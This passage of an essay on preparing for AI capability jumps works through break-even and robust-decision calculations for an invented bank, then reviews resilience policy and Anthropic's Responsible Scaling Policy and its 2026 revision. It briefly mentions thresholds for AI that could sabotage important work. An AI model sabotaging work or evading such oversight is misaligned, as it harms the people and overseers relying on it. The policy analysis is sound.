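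p* = K / [L × (T<sub>u</sub> − T<sub>p</sub>)] = 0.2 / [1 × (9 − 3)] ≈ 3.3%

Preparing therefore saves money on average if the chance of such a tool is above about 1 in 30. A bank that can afford to prepare but chooses not to is acting as if the chance were lower.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| Preparation shortens the response only to six months | 6.7% |
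| Preparation costs $2 million | 33% |
| Fraud costs $10 million a month | 0.3% |
| Preparation costs only $5,000 of staff time | 0.08% |

The bank can get K from a supplier's quote and estimate the response times by rehearsing. L has to come from a scenario, so it is the easiest number to exaggerate. If a vendor persuades the bank that fraud would cost $100 million a month, the break-even probability falls to 0.03%, which is low enough for almost any fear to justify a purchase. The formula also assumes steady losses. If thefts double every week, as in the earlier example of cloned voices, each month saved is worth far more and the break-even probability is lower.

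The formula can also account for the argument from scarce attention. If the fraud manager could use the same $200,000 to prevent $400,000 of harm to customers the bank is already failing, the true cost of preparing is $400,000 and the break-even probability doubles. But the new checks would also help if an ordinary criminal gang got past the old ones. If there is a 2% chance of that, the AI tool needs to add only about 1.3 percentage points for the new checks to break even.

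Narayanan and Kapoor object to using probabilities for AI risk at all. They argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Estimates of AI risk have neither, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to put little trust in a precise figure such as 4.1%. It is less damaging to a break-even calculation, which requires only a judgment about whether the chance is above a certain level. But if the bank's advisers give estimates from 0.1% to 50%, they will still disagree about whether the chance is above a threshold of 3.3%. They should all accept the $5,000 preparation, because even the lowest estimate is above its threshold of 0.08%.

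### Robust decision-making

When advisers disagree that much, the bank can look for a measure that works tolerably well whoever is right. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method for this that they developed at RAND, a US policy research organization. Analysts usually predict the future and then find the best plan for it. In robust decision-making, they start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails. The method has four steps:

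1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. They don't have to agree on probabilities.
2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. The decision-makers weigh the cost of fixing those weaknesses. They then choose a plan or go back to the start with a better one.

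The invented bank can do a small version of this by hand. Suppose its advisers can imagine two attacks on the payment website. An AI tool could defeat the login check, or it could deceive customers' employees into approving payments. A $300,000 filter would stop the login attack within a month, but not the deception. The prepared replacement, which makes a second employee approve each payment on a separate device, would stop either attack within three months. The bank could also install the replacement now for $5 million. The table shows the total cost of each option in millions of dollars.

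| Option | No jump | Login attack | Deception | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare nothing | 0 | 9 | 9 | 7.7 |
| Buy the filter | 0.3 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| Prepare the replacement | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Install the replacement now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Regret is the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in the same future. Preparing the replacement is the cheapest choice in only one column, but its regret never exceeds $1.9 million. A cautious bank could choose it without deciding which future is likely.

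Lempert and colleagues also ask what someone would have to believe to prefer a different option, which extends the break-even calculation to several unknowns. At a 2% chance of the deception, the filter is cheaper on average than the prepared replacement only if the login attack is more than 11% likely. The advisers can then argue about whether the login attack is that likely instead of about the future of AI.

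The method has worked on larger problems. In 2005 a water agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. Lempert and colleagues tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, and in about 120 it cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. Nearly all these expensive futures combined less rain, less water soaking into the ground, and a large effect of climate change on imported water. The researchers then tested a version that kept the plan's early steps but had the agency compare supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set level. This reduced the number of expensive futures to about 30. The agency adopted this approach with some extra recycling and storage, which reduced the number to 25.

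These are counts of simulated futures, so they do not mean the original plan had a 60% chance of failing. Water shortages also build slowly enough for a check every five years to catch them. A bank that copied the schedule would notice a jump in AI capability years late, though it could copy the idea of deciding its response in advance.

In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office couldn't predict whether future Congresses would compensate uninsured victims, so they assumed no compensation and found that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. But assuming no compensation was itself a rather unlikely forecast. RAND tried every level of compensation from none to full and found that the guarantee would save money at almost all of them. Congress renewed the guarantee.

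The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, worry that robust decision-making may reintroduce probabilities. A plan is robust if it does well in a wide range of futures, but measuring how wide the range is may amount to weighting the futures. If the bank's staff list five versions of the login attack and one of the deception, the filter does well in most of the listed futures only because of how they wrote the list. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection may be answerable. Comparing the largest regrets, as in the table, avoids this problem because repeating a column doesn't change the largest regret. But one extreme and barely credible column could decide the result, so someone still has to judge which futures are plausible.

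The method also can't test a plan against a future that nobody has thought of. It does help people think of more futures, because they look for ones where their favorite plan fails and add those to the test. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the idea that a plan that works in many known futures is also more likely to work in unknown ones, but they aren't sure about endorsing it. The idea seems reasonable when the plan works for a general reason. For example, requiring a second employee's approval can stop many kinds of theft, but a filter for one attack probably stops only that attack.

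### What each preparation assumes

None of the common ways to prepare for a capability jump requires knowing when it will happen. They differ in how much an organization has to know about the kind and size of the jump, and all of them fail if the jump comes before they are in place.

| Preparation | Kind of jump | Size of jump | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger thresholds and if-then commitments | Someone must name it | Someone must set the level | Tests must finish in time |
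| Stress tests and exercises | One scenario at a time | Set by the scenario | Staff must fix what they find in time |
| Early access for defenders | A broad field, such as hacking | Small enough for defenders to fix the weaknesses | A developer must control the release |
| Reserve staff and authority to halt a system | Almost any that affects the system | Small enough for the reserve to cope | Staff must notice quickly |
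| General resilience | Almost any | Small enough to recover from | Some measures take years |

The best way to find out how quickly an organization can really respond is to run an exercise. A bank may believe it can replace its security checks in three months and discover in a rehearsal that the only engineer who understands them has retired. The exercise helps only if somebody then trains a successor. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus, which showed that the country's plans were inadequate. Many of the recommendations had still not been fully carried out when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. The official inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planning concentrated on flu. An organization can reduce the risk of preparing for the wrong event by changing the scenario each time, but it has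 less control over whether anyone acts on the results.

Early access, as in Project Glasswing, lets defenders start before attackers. This works only if a developer has the capability first and chooses to share it. And defenders who test the model in April can't prepare for abilities others add later with better tools, the kind of gain Goemans and colleagues describe.

Giving someone the authority to halt a system requires the fewest assumptions about what will cause trouble. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff tried to repair the system while it was running, and one attempted fix made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Someone with clear authority to disconnect the system could have done so after five minutes and prevented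 most of the loss without knowing what was wrong.

Stock exchanges introduced market-wide "circuit breakers", which halt trading automatically, after the crash of 1987. Regulators added more after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in a broad share index stops most US trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020 because of a pandemic, which the designers had not needed to foresee. But China's version, introduced in January 2016, lasted only four trading days. It stopped trading after a 5% fall, and investors seem to have rushed to sell before that happened. People who know about a trigger may change their behavior because of it, and a trigger that ordinary events can set off may itself cause trouble.

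A halt also leaves work undone, so the bank needs people who can do it. Keeping twenty trained telephone agents lowers what Collingridge called the control cost, though it looks wasteful while the chatbot is running. Such reserves don't help much if the attack targets something the bank can't switch off, such as its customers' trust in phone calls.

### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic AI risk. By this they mean acting before a harm occurs in order to limit the damage when it does. They divide the measures into four groups:

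- **Society in general:** protecting a free press and fair labor markets, for example.
- **Capacity:** employing more technical experts in government, paying for research on risks and requiring developers to be more open.
- **Defenses:** setting up early-warning systems and incident reporting, protecting whistleblowers, and helping defenders adopt AI.
- **Spreading power:** encouraging competition, openly released models and a variety of regulators.

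They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help however AI develops. They are mostly right that the policies would help, but a harmless policy can still be a poor use of money. A government with a limited budget has to choose between better incident reporting and more cybersecurity staff, and the label doesn't help it decide which to fund first.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the last group of measures depends on their own forecast. Open models and competition make society more resilient if AI remains a tool that people control, but they could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool, they recommend these measures, though cautiously, and advise governments to be ready to change course. However, as the section on Collingridge explained, a government can't change course on a model whose weights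 are already public, so this part of the plan commits society to one future more than it prepares society for several.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because everyone who relies on the restriction is unprepared if a model leaks. They prefer defenses close to the possible harm. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for instance, hinder a terrorist whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library. This is sound advice about where to put defenses, but it doesn't rule out a temporary restriction that gives defenders time to build them. In 2025 they thought that automated searches for software flaws tended to favor defenders. The attacks of autumn 2026 are evidence against that view, at least in the short run.

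Resilience helped the shipping company Maersk recover after malicious software called NotPetya disabled its computers around the world in June 2017. The company rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and its chairman said that employees handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand in the meantime. These skills would have been just as useful if an AI agent had caused the damage. But Maersk was also lucky that a power cut had disconnected a computer in its Ghana office before the attack, which let it recover essential network data. The company still lost up to $300 million.

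### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, an organization names a capability in advance and promises a response if it appears. The best-known example is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2023. If a model passed a certain level of skill at, say, helping people make biological weapons, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic described the next set of safeguards in detail and left the later ones largely undefined. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The idea has also influenced laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for model developers.

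Some evidence suggests that the commitment changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which include programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse without something like it (Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). The work involved many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build the filters into live products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. A public goal showed these departments that the work mattered to the company's leaders. Karnofsky is an employee describing his employer's success, but he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

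Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold was harder than writing the threshold down. According to Anthropic (2026), its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, though the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

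The bank could have similar trouble with a much simpler trigger. Suppose it promises to suspend its voice check if a cloned voice ever gets past it in a quarterly test. If the best cloning tool succeeds 5% of the time, a test with 20 attempts has a 36% chance of missing the problem, and one with 60 attempts has a 5% chance. This test measures the bank's own weakness directly, so its results are easier to interpret than those of a general test of what a model knows.

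Thresholds also work only for the capabilities they cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons and for AI that could sabotage important work or do the research of large expert teams. It has none for cyberattacks, which earlier versions had kept under assessment. The omission may have been deliberate, since the policy covers only the most catastrophic risks. But when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, the model's most worrying skill was cyberattacks, and Anthropic had to rely on judgment because it had no threshold for them.

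### Anthropic's February 2026 change

Version 3.0 also removed the policy's most demanding promise, found in earlier versions, that Anthropic would pause training or delay a release if it reached the next capability level without the required safeguards. From February 24, 2026, the company separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strongest safeguards into the second category. It kept its existing protections and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals.

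Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered. Governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. One company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, which RAND had judged "currently not possible". The new policy adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

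Karnofsky also argues that the promise was distorting the company's judgment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop development, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious and achievable, as the ASL-3 filters were.

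The critics mostly accept that the old promise was unworkable, but object that Anthropic had let people rely on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes him and credits the company for admitting the change before it had to break the promise in practice. But he concludes that Anthropic now offers "no commitments, only statements of intent", and he expects the change to make cooperation between companies harder. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

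The promise had always been weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second version broadened this exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, Anthropic in effect starts with weaker safeguards instead of strong ones, and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

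Mowshowitz goes slightly too far, because some commitments remain. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also promises that if it has a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and that model gives it a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead, and the promise lapses if it no longer believes it does. Its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally approve the risk reports. Outside review is required only if the model is very capable and the company removes important information from the public report.

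Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably, because they think an honest weak promise is better than a strong one that the company won't keep. They still worry that it makes the release of a dangerous model more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level, either of which it could realistically have kept to.

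Karnofsky's point about pressure is persuasive, but making an unwelcome test result less burdensome is only one way to deal with it. Another is to let someone who doesn't bear the burden judge the result. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by an early advocate of such policies, had warned that voluntary ones were no substitute for regulation, and this episode supports the warning. A regulator can hold competitors to the same rule, which also removes much of the reason for abandoning it. In the meantime, a company can keep rewriting its own rules, and Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by May 26.

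A bank's promises would come under the same pressure. The bank would probably keep its fraud team's promise to suspend the voice check after a failed test if customers already had another way to prove who they were. If keeping the promise meant closing the phone line for nine weeks, managers would have a strong reason to call the test inconclusive.
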